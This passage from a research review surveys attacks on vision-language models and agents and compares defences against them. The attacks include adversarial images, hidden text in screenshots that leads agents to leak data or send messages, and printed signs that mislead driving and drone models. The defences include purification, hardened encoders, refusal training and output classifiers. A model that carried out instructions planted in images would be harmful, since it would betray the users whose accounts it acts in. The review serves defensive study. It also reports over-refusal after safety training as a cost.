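$$p(y\mid x_{\text{adv}},\,q_1,\,w,\,q_2)$$

The instruction is in the conversation history, where it looks like the model's own decision, and it keeps influencing later replies. The model could still answer questions about the picture. But the user sees the announcement, so the attack isn't well hidden. The paper gives example conversations but no success rates.

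*Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) measured how often such attacks work on a LLaVA model built on Llama-2-13B-Chat. It tested three kinds of control over an innocent user's assistant. One image was meant to make the model reply with an exact sentence whatever the user asked, another to make it write a command that would e-mail the user's request to the attacker, and a third to make it answer as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome.

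For the false belief, the researchers ran the model with an ordinary picture $x$ and a written statement $s$ about the tower's move. They then looked for an image that had the same effect without the statement, for many different requests $c$:

$$p(y\mid x_{\text{adv}},c)\approx p(y\mid x,s,c)$$

They matched the probabilities of possible next tokens instead of finished answers. Most requests have nothing to do with Paris, so the answers would be nearly the same with or without the statement, but the probabilities still shift slightly, and the search can use those shifts.

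The table shows success rates in per cent on requests that the researchers had not used to compute the images.

| Largest change to a pixel value (of 255) | Exact sentence | Leaked request | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100 | 100 | 85 |
| 32 | 100 | 96 | 40 |
| 16 | 99 | 90 | 10 |
| 8 | 99 | 73 | 5 |
| 4 | 94 | 80 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two attacks needed only changes that a person would hardly notice. The false-belief attack needed far larger ones, so the abstract's claims of success above 80% and small image changes don't both hold for that attack. Its results also come from only 20 questions. Still, the model did more than repeat a memorised phrase, since it named the Tiber when asked which river runs beside the tower.

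An attacker who controls only part of a web page can't alter the whole screenshot. When Bailey and colleagues confined the changes to a fixed square covering 7% of the image, the exact sentence still appeared 95% of the time, but the leak worked only 4% of the time. Enlarging the square to about 20% of the image raised the leak's success rate to 92%. If the square could appear anywhere, it had to cover half the image before the exact sentence appeared reliably, and the leak never worked at that size.

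A single image computed against both LLaVA and InstructBLIP made LLaVA produce the exact sentence on 99.8% of requests and InstructBLIP on 80.6%. Such images generally fail to transfer to models they weren't computed against, and this one never worked on BLIP-2 with a FlanT5 backbone. Text that the model can read in an image doesn't have this limitation, and most later work relies on such text.

### An instruction on a shop's web page

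Suppose a user asks an assistant to order the cheapest black umbrella from an online shop. The assistant takes a screenshot of the page, which contains a notice telling customers to choose a handle before ordering. Small print in a photo of the umbrella tells AI assistants to add gift wrapping.

*SnapGuard* (2026) describes how an agent of this type chooses its next action. In simplified form, it is

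$$a_t=\pi(p,\,h_t,\,x_t)$$

where $\pi$ is the model, $p$ holds the developer's and the user's instructions, $h_t$ the earlier screenshots and actions, and $x_t$ the current screenshot. Both the notice and the small print reach the model through $x_t$, as visual tokens. Both are commands, and both come from the shop.

The assistant has to act on the notice, because it can't order the umbrella without choosing a handle. A rule like "never follow instructions in a picture" would therefore make it useless for shopping. But it should treat the small print only as part of what the page contains and leave the wrapping out. Nothing earlier in the process separates the two lines, so the assistant has to work out, as it chooses each action, whether that action serves the user's request. If it adds the wrapping by mistake, the wrapped umbrella becomes part of $h_t$, and at the next step the wrapping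 may look like something the user wanted.

Instruction tuning doesn't teach a model to distinguish the user's instructions from commands that appear in an image. In InstructBLIP's training data, for example, the instruction always came as text, and the picture held only information needed for the answer. Datasets such as TextCaps and OCR-VQA trained the model to read and use words in pictures. The backbone had separately learned from text that it should usually carry out commands in its input. Training does little to teach the model to read a command without following it unless a developer adds examples in which that is the right response.

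An injected instruction is harder to reject when it resembles the user's task. In *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) planted instructions in e-mails and gave an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro one of two harmless jobs. The agent attempted the planted task in 96.7% of cases when its job was to reply to the e-mails, and in 16.7% when its job was to summarise them. Sending a message is a normal step in replying to e-mail but not in summarising it.

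### Agents that act on screenshots

The e-mail experiment is part of a larger test of 306 cases on imitations of five services: a shop, a travel site, a news site, a chat program and an e-mail client. The planted instructions, which were to do such things as upload a private file or send a message, appeared as pop-ups, chat messages or e-mails. A person watching the screen could easily have seen them. But people hand tasks to an agent so that they don't have to watch, and Cao and colleagues assume that nobody is watching.

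The tests covered two kinds of agent. Computer-use agents work from screenshots and can control the whole machine. Browser agents can act only within the browser, but they can also read the page's underlying code, including the planted text. Three language models decided by majority vote whether each agent had completed the planted task. The table gives selected success rates in per cent.

| Agent | Shop | Travel | News | Chat | E-mail |
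|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, computer use | 4.4 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 51.3 | 44.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, computer use | 31.7 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 46.2 | 37.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, browser | 100.0 | 98.3 | 96.5 | 16.7 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5, browser | 96.5 | 84.2 | 96.5 | 76.7 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, browser | 96.5 | 84.2 | 84.2 | 73.3 | 46.7 |

Only the first two rows are evidence about images, because the browser agents in the other rows could read the same instructions as text. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did worse than the older Sonnet 3.5 on all three sites with pop-ups. On the travel site, it recognised the attack in 16.7% of cases, compared with 64.4% for Sonnet 3.5.

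Cao and colleagues credit Anthropic's built-in protections for the gap between Sonnet 3.7's computer-use and browser results. They may be right, but the browser agent also received the instructions through a second channel, which could explain the gap too. The order is reversed on the chat program, but the percentages imply only 13 chat cases for computer use and ten for browsers, so the reversal could be chance. They also found that adding a warning to the system prompt made no consistent difference, and they report no later test showing whether the developers fixed the weakness.

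More recent studies restrict the attacker further. In *MIRAGE* (2026), the attacker controls a single bounded region of an otherwise trustworthy page, like the seller who supplies the umbrella photograph. *AgentHijack* (2026) again uses computed pixels, placing a patch without readable words on web pages. In 600 online cases and control experiments, it separately measures whether the model produced the attacker's text, whether that text became an action, and whether the action had the intended consequence. Bailey and colleagues measured only the first. In a real agent, a command can still fail because it is malformed or another part of the system blocks it.

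### Flaws in released products

Products often shrink a large picture before the model processes it. Shrinking combines several pixels into one, and some count for more than others. An attacker can adjust the pixels that count most so that the picture looks harmless at full size but shows legible writing once shrunk. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes such an attack on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. When the user uploaded the picture, the assistant sent data from their calendar to the attacker's email address.

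This worked without the user's approval because a connected automation service was set to approve every action. The method also worked on five other products or interfaces, including Gemini's website, Google Assistant on an Android phone and Genspark. In Vertex AI Studio, Google's tool for developers, the screen showed the full-size picture while the model received the reduced one. Trail of Bits, a security company, gives no success rates and mentions no fix. Google acknowledged the research but treated the problem as a risk for users who switch off safeguards, not a flaw in the default product. However, the default configuration for the automation service approved actions automatically.

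*Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib of the browser company Brave, describes a flaw in Comet, a competing browser from Perplexity with a built-in assistant. They report that a web page can contain text too faint for people to notice. If the user takes a screenshot of the page and asks the assistant about it, the assistant may carry out the hidden instruction using its browser tools. Chaikin and Sahib reported the flaw to Perplexity on 1 October 2025 and published it on 21 October. They give no success rate and don't say that Perplexity had fixed it.

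An assistant in a browser acts with the user's logins, so an instruction on one site can make it act in their e-mail or bank account on another. Both disclosures show that an attack is possible, but neither reports how often it works.

### How much of this is special to images?

Injected text exploits the same central weakness. Before the screenshot flaw was described, Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* had described an attack on Comet through the ordinary text of a web page. Willison quotes its explanation that Comet passed page text to its language model without distinguishing it from the user's instructions. Another browser, Fellou, showed some resistance to hidden instructions but followed visible ones on a page that the user had only asked it to open.

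Even the Comet screenshot attack may have depended little on the model's image input. Chaikin and Sahib suspect that separate software transcribed the writing in the screenshot and passed the text to the model. In that case, the picture only got the instruction past the user and the text filters.

Bailey and colleagues' results also suggest that images are useful mainly for concealment. The written statement about the Eiffel Tower worked on all 20 questions, and the best image imitating it on 17. Images did work better than optimised text. A search for token strings to force the exact sentence succeeded on only 13.5% of requests, and the same kind of search never produced the leak.

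Text can also be hidden, for instance in parts of a page's code that the browser doesn't display. Cao and colleagues note that attacks through page code don't work on agents that rely on screenshots. Relying on screenshots does, however, create other places to hide an attack.

### Signs that robots and vehicles read

A camera on a vehicle records whatever is in front of it, so an attacker can reach the model with a printed sign, without access to any computer. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CHAI* on GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They searched for the wording and appearance of a sign that would make the model give a particular wrong output. The attacker knows the model's task and system prompt but doesn't need its weights.

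The figures in the table show how often, in per cent, the model gave the output the attacker wanted. The images in the first three rows were not used in the search. For the last two rows, the researchers printed the signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robotic car that should have stopped for an obstacle.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
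|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof for a drone to land on | 0.0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| Finding a police car from a drone | 0.0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
| Driving | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Robotic car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
| Robotic car, sign beside the route | 4.3 | 92.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |

GPT-4o was more vulnerable to signs, even though it made fewer mistakes without them. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to its better reading. Weaker reading would also explain why plain writing had failed on Bagdasaryan and colleagues' models in 2023. In one reply, GPT-4o noted that the car could hit something if it moved forward, then took the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe.

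The appearance of the sign mattered too. In the landing task, a plain sign with effective wording fooled GPT-4o 25.5% of the time, and optimising its colours raised this to 72.8% on the images used in the search. In a flight simulator, the drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but flew to the hazardous one in 92% of runs when the sign was present. The robotic car tests lack a control with a neutral sign, so they don't show how much of the effect comes from the words. Burbano and colleagues tested general-purpose models, not a commercial vehicle, and offer only ideas for defences.

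Some of these signs deceive the model without giving it an instruction. In the police car task, the researchers labelled a civilian car as a police car, which might fool a person as well. Separating instructions from data wouldn't help there, because the model would still have to determine whether the label was true.

Road signs also complicate the idea that a model should obey only its user, because a driver has to obey many commands from strangers. *SnapGuard*'s shopping agents, by contrast, can treat a page's commands with suspicion. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) includes two edited street scenes in which a model makes opposite mistakes. In one, it turns right because of an advertisement. In the other, it continues past a "Road Closed" sign after its user has told it to drive forward.

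## Which defences work, and at what cost?

An uploaded picture passes through a vision encoder, a connector and a backbone, and a developer can add a defence at each stage. Every defence adds computing time, lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures or makes the model refuse harmless requests. A defence can easily look good if it is tested only on attacks designed without it in mind. A harder test uses an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and tries to get around it.

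### Cleaning the image

An adversarial image depends on a precise pattern of pixels, so disturbing the pattern may be enough to disarm it. Qi and colleagues tried this on their own attack with DiffPure, an existing method of diffusion purification. It mixes the image with random noise, then has a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates pictures, take the noise out again. The mixture is

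$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\eta$$

where $x_0$ is the uploaded image, $\eta$ is the noise and $\alpha_t$ sets the proportions. At a noise level $\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$ of 0.5, for example, the mixture is 0.87 times the image plus 0.5 times the noise. The noise drowns out the attacker's small changes, along with some genuine detail, and the diffusion model fills in what an ordinary picture would probably show there.

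The table shows what percentage of MiniGPT-4's continuations were toxic with each of four adversarial images. With an ordinary image and no attack, 34.8% were toxic.

| Largest change to a pixel value (of 255) | Not purified | Noise level 0.25 | Noise level 0.5 | Noise level 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 53.6 | 49.8 | 37.5 | 48.1 |
| 32 | 59.4 | 48.8 | 32.7 | 36.1 |
| 64 | 67.2 | 29.9 | 37.1 | 39.3 |
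| No limit | 66.0 | 33.8 | 32.8 | 31.0 |

The middle noise level, 0.5, brought all four images close to the ordinary rate. Qi and colleagues conclude that all three levels work, but this slightly overstates the result, since the image with the smallest changes kept most of its effect at the other two levels. It's odd that the subtlest image was the hardest to clean. Each row covers only one image, so a developer couldn't assume 0.5 is the right setting elsewhere.

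Purification can at best return a model to the way it behaves with an ordinary picture. That would hardly help InstructBLIP, which answered more than 90% of VLGuard's unsafe requests with ordinary pictures. Purification also can't stop attacks that use readable words or meaningful scenes, because the diffusion model is meant to restore the picture a person would see, including any words. Adding enough noise to make those words illegible would also make the text illegible in the menus and receipts that users upload.

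An adaptive attacker can include the purification step $P$ in the calculation, much as earlier attackers simulated rounding and quantisation. The noise is different each time, so the attacker looks for changes $\delta$ that work on average:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[\mathcal{L}(P(x+\delta,\eta))\big]$$

An attack designed to account for DiffPure takes far more computation, because every step involves running the diffusion model several times, but DiffPure's randomness alone doesn't rule it out. Qi and colleagues warn that DiffPure might fail against such an attack, and their results don't include one.

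Disturbances that need less computation can work well if the attacker doesn't expect them. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, applied strong random transformations to each image before an ordinary VLM processed it. Under attack, the VLM's performance at captioning and answering questions rose from near zero to about the level of models with hardened encoders, with little loss on images that hadn't been attacked. However, the attacker in this test had the model's weights but didn't know about the transformations. A service that relied on this defence would have to keep it secret, and an attacker could still guess that it was using something similar.

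### Hardening the vision encoder

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks so that it learns to produce the right output despite them. Qi and colleagues considered this too computationally demanding for models the size of modern language models. The method in *Robust CLIP* (2024) needs much less computation because it trains only the vision encoder, which took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP originally.

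For each training picture $x_i$, a program searches for an altered version $z$ whose features differ as much as possible from those that the original encoder $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ gives the unaltered picture. No pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. The program then adjusts the new encoder $\phi$ to reduce that difference:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x_i)\big\|^2$$

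If this loss reached zero, the new encoder would produce the same features for both altered and unaltered pictures as the original encoder did for the unaltered ones. A developer can therefore put the new encoder, called FARE, into an existing VLM without retraining the connector or the backbone.

An older method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to match altered pictures with the names of the objects in them. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes overfitting as a weakness of TeCoA that FARE was meant to reduce. TeCoA's training also depends only on the direction of each feature vector, so the lengths can drift. This doesn't affect a classifier that compares directions, but it can affect a VLM because the connector uses the whole vector.

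The table shows results, in per cent, for LLaVA-1.5-7B with different vision encoders. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. VQAv2 has questions about photographs, and TextVQA has questions about writing in them. The last column shows how often an attacker could force the model to produce an exact sentence.

| Encoder | VQAv2, no attack | VQAv2, attacked | TextVQA, no attack | TextVQA, attacked | Sentence forced |
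|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.5 | 0.0 | 37.1 | 0.0 | 100 |
| FARE, trained with 2 steps | 71.7 | 23.0 | 31.9 | 9.1 | 2.0 |
| FARE, trained with 4 steps | 68.3 | 30.5 | 27.6 | 10.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained with 4 steps | 63.2 | 31.7 | 20.7 | 9.3 | 0.0 |

These tests are adaptive because the attacker used the gradients of the VLM with the hardened encoder in place. The outputs the attacker tried to force included a command to e-mail the user's query to someone and an invitation to visit a website, both typical aims of prompt injection. The attacker made 150 attempts against each encoder, so even zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of about 2%.

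The attacker could still make the model give wrong answers. With the stronger FARE encoder, the model's accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 68.3% without an attack to 30.5% with one. The defence also reduces accuracy when there is no attack, most visibly on reading text in images, such as labels, where the score falls from 37.1% to 27.6%.

Hardened encoders also resist adversarial images computed on other models. Images computed against LLaVA ruined the captions of OpenFlamingo, a VLM with a different backbone and connector but the same CLIP encoder, and images computed against OpenFlamingo ruined LLaVA's captions. The images no longer had this effect when either model had a hardened encoder. This defence could therefore also weaken the transfer attacks that make several models describe a panda as a dog.

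FARE is less suited to stopping jailbreaks. Qi and colleagues point out that a jailbreaker doesn't need to hide changes to an image, since the person uploading it is the attacker. They changed pixel values by 16 steps or more, or without any limit, whereas FARE was trained on changes of up to 2 or 4 steps. Small limits make more sense for prompt injection, where the attacker usually wants the victim to see nothing unusual.

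Malik and colleagues argue that an encoder can't become as robust if its features have to stay close to those of CLIP. They took encoders adversarially trained on web-scale collections of images and text, then trained LLaVA's connector and backbone to work with them. Under strong attacks, captions scored 28 points higher on average than with FARE-style plug-in encoders, and question-answering accuracy was 11.7% higher. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) had also reported significant benefits from this kind of pretraining.

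To predict which encoders would suit a VLM, Malik and colleagues fitted a linear map from each encoder's features to CLIP's and tested how well the mapped features classified attacked pictures. Encoders adversarially trained on images and text did well. Those trained only to classify ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, did much worse, although some resist attacks well on classification itself.

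Adversarial training on the whole VLM added a further 1.9 points on captions and 4.3% on questions when the model used a hardened encoder. With ordinary CLIP, it made the model worse on both attacked and unattacked images. A likely reason is that the training adjusts the connector and the backbone, which cannot recover an answer from features the attack has already corrupted.

The hardened models produced substantially less toxic text under white-box jailbreak attacks of every strength tested, even though their training included no jailbreak examples. Toxic text is only a rough stand-in for answers to harmful requests, but the result suggests that a better encoder helps with more than captions. This defence requires adversarial pretraining on a huge scale and training a new VLM on the resulting encoder. It would not stop typographic images, because a robust encoder is supposed to pass on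 readable words.

### Teaching refusals with pictures

When an attack uses readable words or meaningful scenes, the model itself has to recognise the harm. Zong and colleagues built a training set for this as part of VLGuard. It has 977 harmful images, each with an answer explaining what is wrong, and 1,023 harmless ones. As in the test set, each harmless image comes with a safe instruction paired with a helpful answer and an unsafe instruction paired with a refusal, so the model can't learn to decide from the picture alone whether to refuse.

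They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on these roughly 3,000 examples and 5,000 ordinary ones from its original training data. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this took less than an hour on two graphics processors. The table shows the percentage of requests that the model answered after different kinds of training. The typographic images come from FigStep, and the last column shows the harmless questions from XSTest that sound alarming.

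| Training added | Typographic images | Unsafe request, harmless image | Harmful image | Harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 | 87.5 | 72.6 | 91.2 |
| Text-only safety data and ordinary data | 87.0 | 85.1 | 56.6 | not reported |
| VLGuard alone | not reported | 0.5 | 0.0 | 41.6 |
| VLGuard and ordinary data | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 80.8 |

Training on text-only safety data stopped LLaVA from answering plain harmful text requests, but hardly changed how often it complied with harmful requests shown as typographic images. Training on VLGuard reduced that rate from 90.4% to zero, although VLGuard's images don't come from FigStep. They include memes and advertisements, which contain writing, so the model had some practice at finding harm in written words. Without a test on harmless typographic images, the zero is weaker evidence, because a model that refused every image of this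 type would score the same.

The training also carried over to a kind of harm it left out. Zong and colleagues trained a version on 500 images, none of them about privacy, and it refused every harmful image about privacy in the test set. Results were weaker on MiniGPT-v2, which still answered 12.4% of the harmful images.

Over-refusal is the main drawback. A model trained on VLGuard alone answered only 41.6% of the harmless XSTest questions, and it might refuse to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program. Its average score on ordinary vision-language benchmarks barely changed (61.4 before, 61.6 after), so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem. Adding 5,000 ordinary examples to the training data brought the rate back up to 80.8%, and 5,000 text-only instructions worked equally well.

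The remaining drop in the share of safe XSTest questions that LLaVA answered, from 91.2% to 80.8%, looks less serious beside its backbone, Vicuna, which answered only 74.0%. The share of unsafe questions that LLaVA answered fell much further, from 26.5% to 6.0%. As a result, $d'$, which measures how well a model separates safe from unsafe questions, rises from 1.98 to about 2.43. The training therefore seems to have made the model better at telling them apart, as well as more cautious.

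Zong and colleagues also ran Qi and colleagues' white-box attack against the trained models. The attack made these models more harmful, but they were still less harmful than the original models under the same attack. Refusal training thus reduces the effect of an adversarial image but does not eliminate it.

Examples of good answers are one way to teach refusals. Preference training instead shows the model a better and a worse answer to the same request. In direct preference optimisation, a common version, the loss for an image $x$ and a request $t$ is

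$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x,t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x,t)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x,t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x,t)}\right]\right)$$

where $y^+$ is the better answer, $y^-$ the worse one, $p_{\text{ref}}$ the model before this training, $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ a constant. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the better answer more than it did before. If the request is unsafe, the refusal is the better answer. If a harmless request comes with the same picture, the refusal is the worse one, so the training can penalise over-refusal directly.

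Whether this protects against disguised requests depends on the examples. In 2026, Azulay and colleagues recommended that developers add jailbreak attempts with pictures to their preference data, but they present this as future work and haven't measured its effect. Reinforcement training that rewards helpfulness and accuracy, as Qwen3-VL's does, won't teach a model to refuse unless the rewards also cover requests that it should refuse.

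### Correcting the model as it runs

A developer who can't or won't retrain a VLM can try to restore the refusals its language backbone learned from text. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024) found that a VLM can often identify its own answer as unsafe, even when a picture led to that answer. In the paper's method, the model checks its answer and, if it classifies the answer as unsafe, describes the picture in words and answers again using the description instead of the picture. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, this improved safety by 37.6% on MM-SafetyBench's pictures that combine a scene with written words, and by 71.3% on VLSafe's harmful requests with harmless photographs. Scores on common benchmarks stayed about the same.

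The size of the VLSafe gain is plausible, since replacing the photographs with captions had removed most of LLaVA's unsafe replies on that set. But Liu, Shang and colleagues object that a caption often misses fine detail in a picture. So a user whose harmless question is flagged by mistake may get a poorer answer. The model also has to write up to two extra texts for each flagged request.

Turning an image into text makes a VLM at best as safe as it is with text prompts. Qwen3-VL-32B complied with most requests in Azulay and colleagues' text cipher, so translating their picture cipher into text would help little. An attacker who knew of the defence could also compute an image that makes the model describe something harmless or overlook the harm in its own answer.

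Liu, Shang and colleagues' own defence shifts the backbone's internal vectors back towards those for text alone. The version with one fixed direction per layer needs little extra computation. Computing a separate shift for each request needs more, because the model has to process the request once without a picture and once with a meaningless one before it can answer. To be effective, the correction has to cover practically the whole network. LLaVA-7B gave unsafe replies to 4.3% of VLSafe's requests when the researchers applied the fixed version to all 32 layers, compared with 16.9% when they applied it only to layers 5 to 24.

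They also compared it with VLGuard's training, using the same judge for both. Unsafe replies are given as percentages, and higher usefulness scores are better.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B with | Unsafe replies, VLSafe | Unsafe replies, jailbreak prompts | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 61.5 | 21.5 | 79.2 |
| Fixed correction | 5.4 | 8.3 | 78.7 |
| Correction for each request | 3.2 | 4.6 | 77.3 |
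| VLGuard training afterwards | 0.2 | 2.3 | 88.1 |
| VLGuard mixed into training | 2.0 | 0.8 | 87.8 |

On this model, VLGuard led to fewer unsafe replies on both sets and more useful answers. On the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, the per-request correction led to slightly fewer unsafe replies than mixed VLGuard training on VLSafe (0.8% against 1.1%), but not on the jailbreak prompts. However, the correction needs no training, and a developer can switch it off or change its strength at any time.

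These tests used ordinary, blank or noisy images, none of them optimised against the correction. Adding a vector doesn't block gradients, so an attacker with the weights could optimise an image against the model with the correction switched on. The correction would probably offer little protection against such an image, because the attacker only has to change the final output and can work around a known shift.

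### Checking the request and the answer

A separate classifier can inspect a model's inputs or outputs. An input classifier faces the same difficulty as the model does in deciding what to refuse, because it has to recognise harm in whatever form the attacker chose. Text-recognition software would catch a request written plainly in an image. But the classifier would have to decode a request written in a cipher of coloured shapes, and if the attacker used a harmless object to stand for something harmful, it would have to work out what the object meant.

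An output classifier computes a score $g(y)$ from the answer $y$ alone, so a given answer gets the same score however the request was disguised. Harmful instructions must contain the harmful information to be of any use, whether the user typed the request, photographed a note or drew symbols.

Azulay and colleagues used Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B, a guard model with 0.6 billion parameters, to check answers to their picture cipher. It flagged most of the answers that complied with the harmful request and rarely flagged refusals. The team attributed the remaining misses partly to the guard's small size and partly to mistakes by the judges who had labelled the answers. Running such a guard beside a VLM with 32 billion parameters adds very little computation.

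This is promising, but refusals are an easy kind of safe text to recognise. The comparison of refusals with compliant answers doesn't measure the guard's false alarms on legitimate answers about medicines, crime novels or computer security, which would matter far more. Even a low rate of false alarms can block many harmless answers. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, then out of 100,000 answers it would block 90 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten blocked answers would be harmless.

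Classifiers also disagree. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, Perspective API found toxic attributes in 53.6% of MiniGPT-4's continuations for one adversarial image, while Detoxify found them in 46.4% in the same test. Qi and colleagues conclude that such filters have limited accuracy and that their false positives can introduce bias and make a model less helpful.

An adaptive attacker can try to disguise the answer as well as the request, for example by getting the model to reply in code. The guard then has to decode the reply, so checking at the end loses its advantage. A second layer of defence still helps if it fails in different cases from the first. If 10% of attacks get past the refusals, 10% get past the filter, and the two failures are independent, only 1% get past both. Attackers try to break that independence by searching for inputs that defeat both layers at once. Yang, Wang and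 colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Faceted Attack*, report an overall success rate of 58.5% against VLMs equipped with defences such as safety training, system prompts and content moderation.

Output classifiers, like refusal training, are poorly suited to stopping prompt injection because the unwanted action may be as harmless as adding gift wrapping. A filter would have to check the action against what the user wanted, which is a different task from recognising dangerous text.

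The table compares the defences by what they cover, what they cost and how they fared against an attacker who knew about them.

| Defence | Attacks covered | Main cost | Test against an adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion purification | Adversarial images | A diffusion model runs on every image, and fine detail may suffer | None reported |
| Random transformations | Adversarial images | Small loss of accuracy | None; the attacker didn't know of them |
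| FARE encoder | Adversarial images with small changes | VQAv2 accuracy falls by 3 to 6 points, TextVQA by 5 to 10 | White-box: an exact sentence forced in 0 to 2% of attempts, but many wrong answers |
| Encoder with large-scale adversarial pretraining | Adversarial images, including some jailbreaks | Very expensive pretraining and a newly trained VLM | White-box: better than plug-in encoders, and less toxic text |
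| Refusal training with images (VLGuard) | Typographic images, harmful pictures and requests | Harmless XSTest questions answered fall from 91.2% to 80.8% | White-box: harm rises, but stays below that of the original models |
| Describing the picture in words | Harmful requests that the backbone would refuse as text | Extra computation and lost detail | None reported |
| Correcting internal vectors | Refusals weakened by the presence of a picture | Small loss of usefulness, and extra computation if done for each request | None reported |
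| Output classifier | Harmful answers, however the user asked | False alarms on legitimate answers | None reported for the small guard alone |

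## How exposed are current models, and can the figures be trusted?

Researchers tested most of the defences above on small open models. The public evidence on assistants in use in late 2026 comes from developers' own tests and a few outside studies. Developers report that their models respond safely to nearly all harmful requests, and OpenAI's results include requests with pictures. Outside testers still get some recent models to answer a large share of harmful requests. Both sets of results can be right, because developers and outside testers use different requests and count different things.

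### What developers report

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a test in which text and an image together make a request that OpenAI's rules disallow. The table shows the percentage of replies that were not unsafe, as reported by OpenAI. Sol is the flagship GPT-5.6 model and Luna is the cheapest.

| Category | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
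| Hate | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| Extremism | 98.7 | 99.5 | 98.6 | 97.5 | 96.6 |
| Self-harm | 98.6 | 99.9 | 98.3 | 98.9 | 99.0 |
| Erotic content | 99.8 | 99.0 | 98.7 | 98.6 | 98.6 |

Scores this close to 100% make it hard to tell the models apart. OpenAI considers the small declines statistically insignificant. If so, the extremism set probably has fewer than about 450 requests, because with more, the drop from 98.6% for GPT-5.5 to 96.6% for Luna would be significant at the usual 5% level.

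OpenAI had the same problem with its older text tests and replaced them with a harder set based on real conversations in which its models had not responded ideally. GPT-5.1 scored 80.8% for hate on that set, compared with 98.1% on the image test. The card's vision section has no comparably hard test.

The four categories also leave out much of what jailbreak researchers study, such as help with hacking or fraud. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a page on the benchmark-score site Wizwand, lists two more categories for earlier models. GPT-5's reasoning version scored 98.8% on illicit content and 100% on attack planning, but the GPT-5.6 card has no image scores for either.

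OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September, generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same image test. The smaller GPT-6 models did about as well as their predecessors, except on erotic content, where they did significantly better.

OpenAI doesn't describe these image requests as disguised, and a model that does very well on plain requests can still do badly against attacks. In a separate test, OpenAI had other models write prompts designed to jailbreak its earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the prompts about high-risk biology, while GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. Because the prompts were designed to jailbreak older models, the comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage. The result is more convincing, though, because half of the prompts came from a model that OpenAI hadn't used to make training data. OpenAI's description of the test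 doesn't mention images, so the improvement may not extend to them.

OpenAI also forecasts how a model will behave by having it write new replies to real ChatGPT conversations. It estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol breaks the harassment policy in about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns. The forecast excludes multimodal conversations, so it doesn't measure how often people get harmful answers in conversations that include images.

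Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives results for single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model responded harmlessly to 96.3% of harmful requests without a system prompt and 98.5% with the prompt used on Claude.ai. The older Opus 4.8 scored slightly higher on both, at 97.5% and 98.8%. Anthropic attributes the gap without a system prompt mainly to answers about illegal drugs and disordered eating that sometimes contained too much practical detail. The card's tables give only an overall rate for each model in each setting, with no separate rate for requests with images.

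Both companies ran these tests without the safeguards they add to their products, such as classifiers that monitor replies. Users may therefore find it harder to get a harmful answer from the products than the testers did.

OpenAI reports that resistance to prompt injection through third-party content rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. This figure is an average over attacks through outside content in general, not a measure of image attacks specifically. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety were in resisting prompt injection, including during computer use, where agents often work from screenshots.

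### Old attacks on newer models

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), an independent evaluation, found that all the language and vision-language models it tested became much less safe under attack, even though they did well on standard benchmarks.

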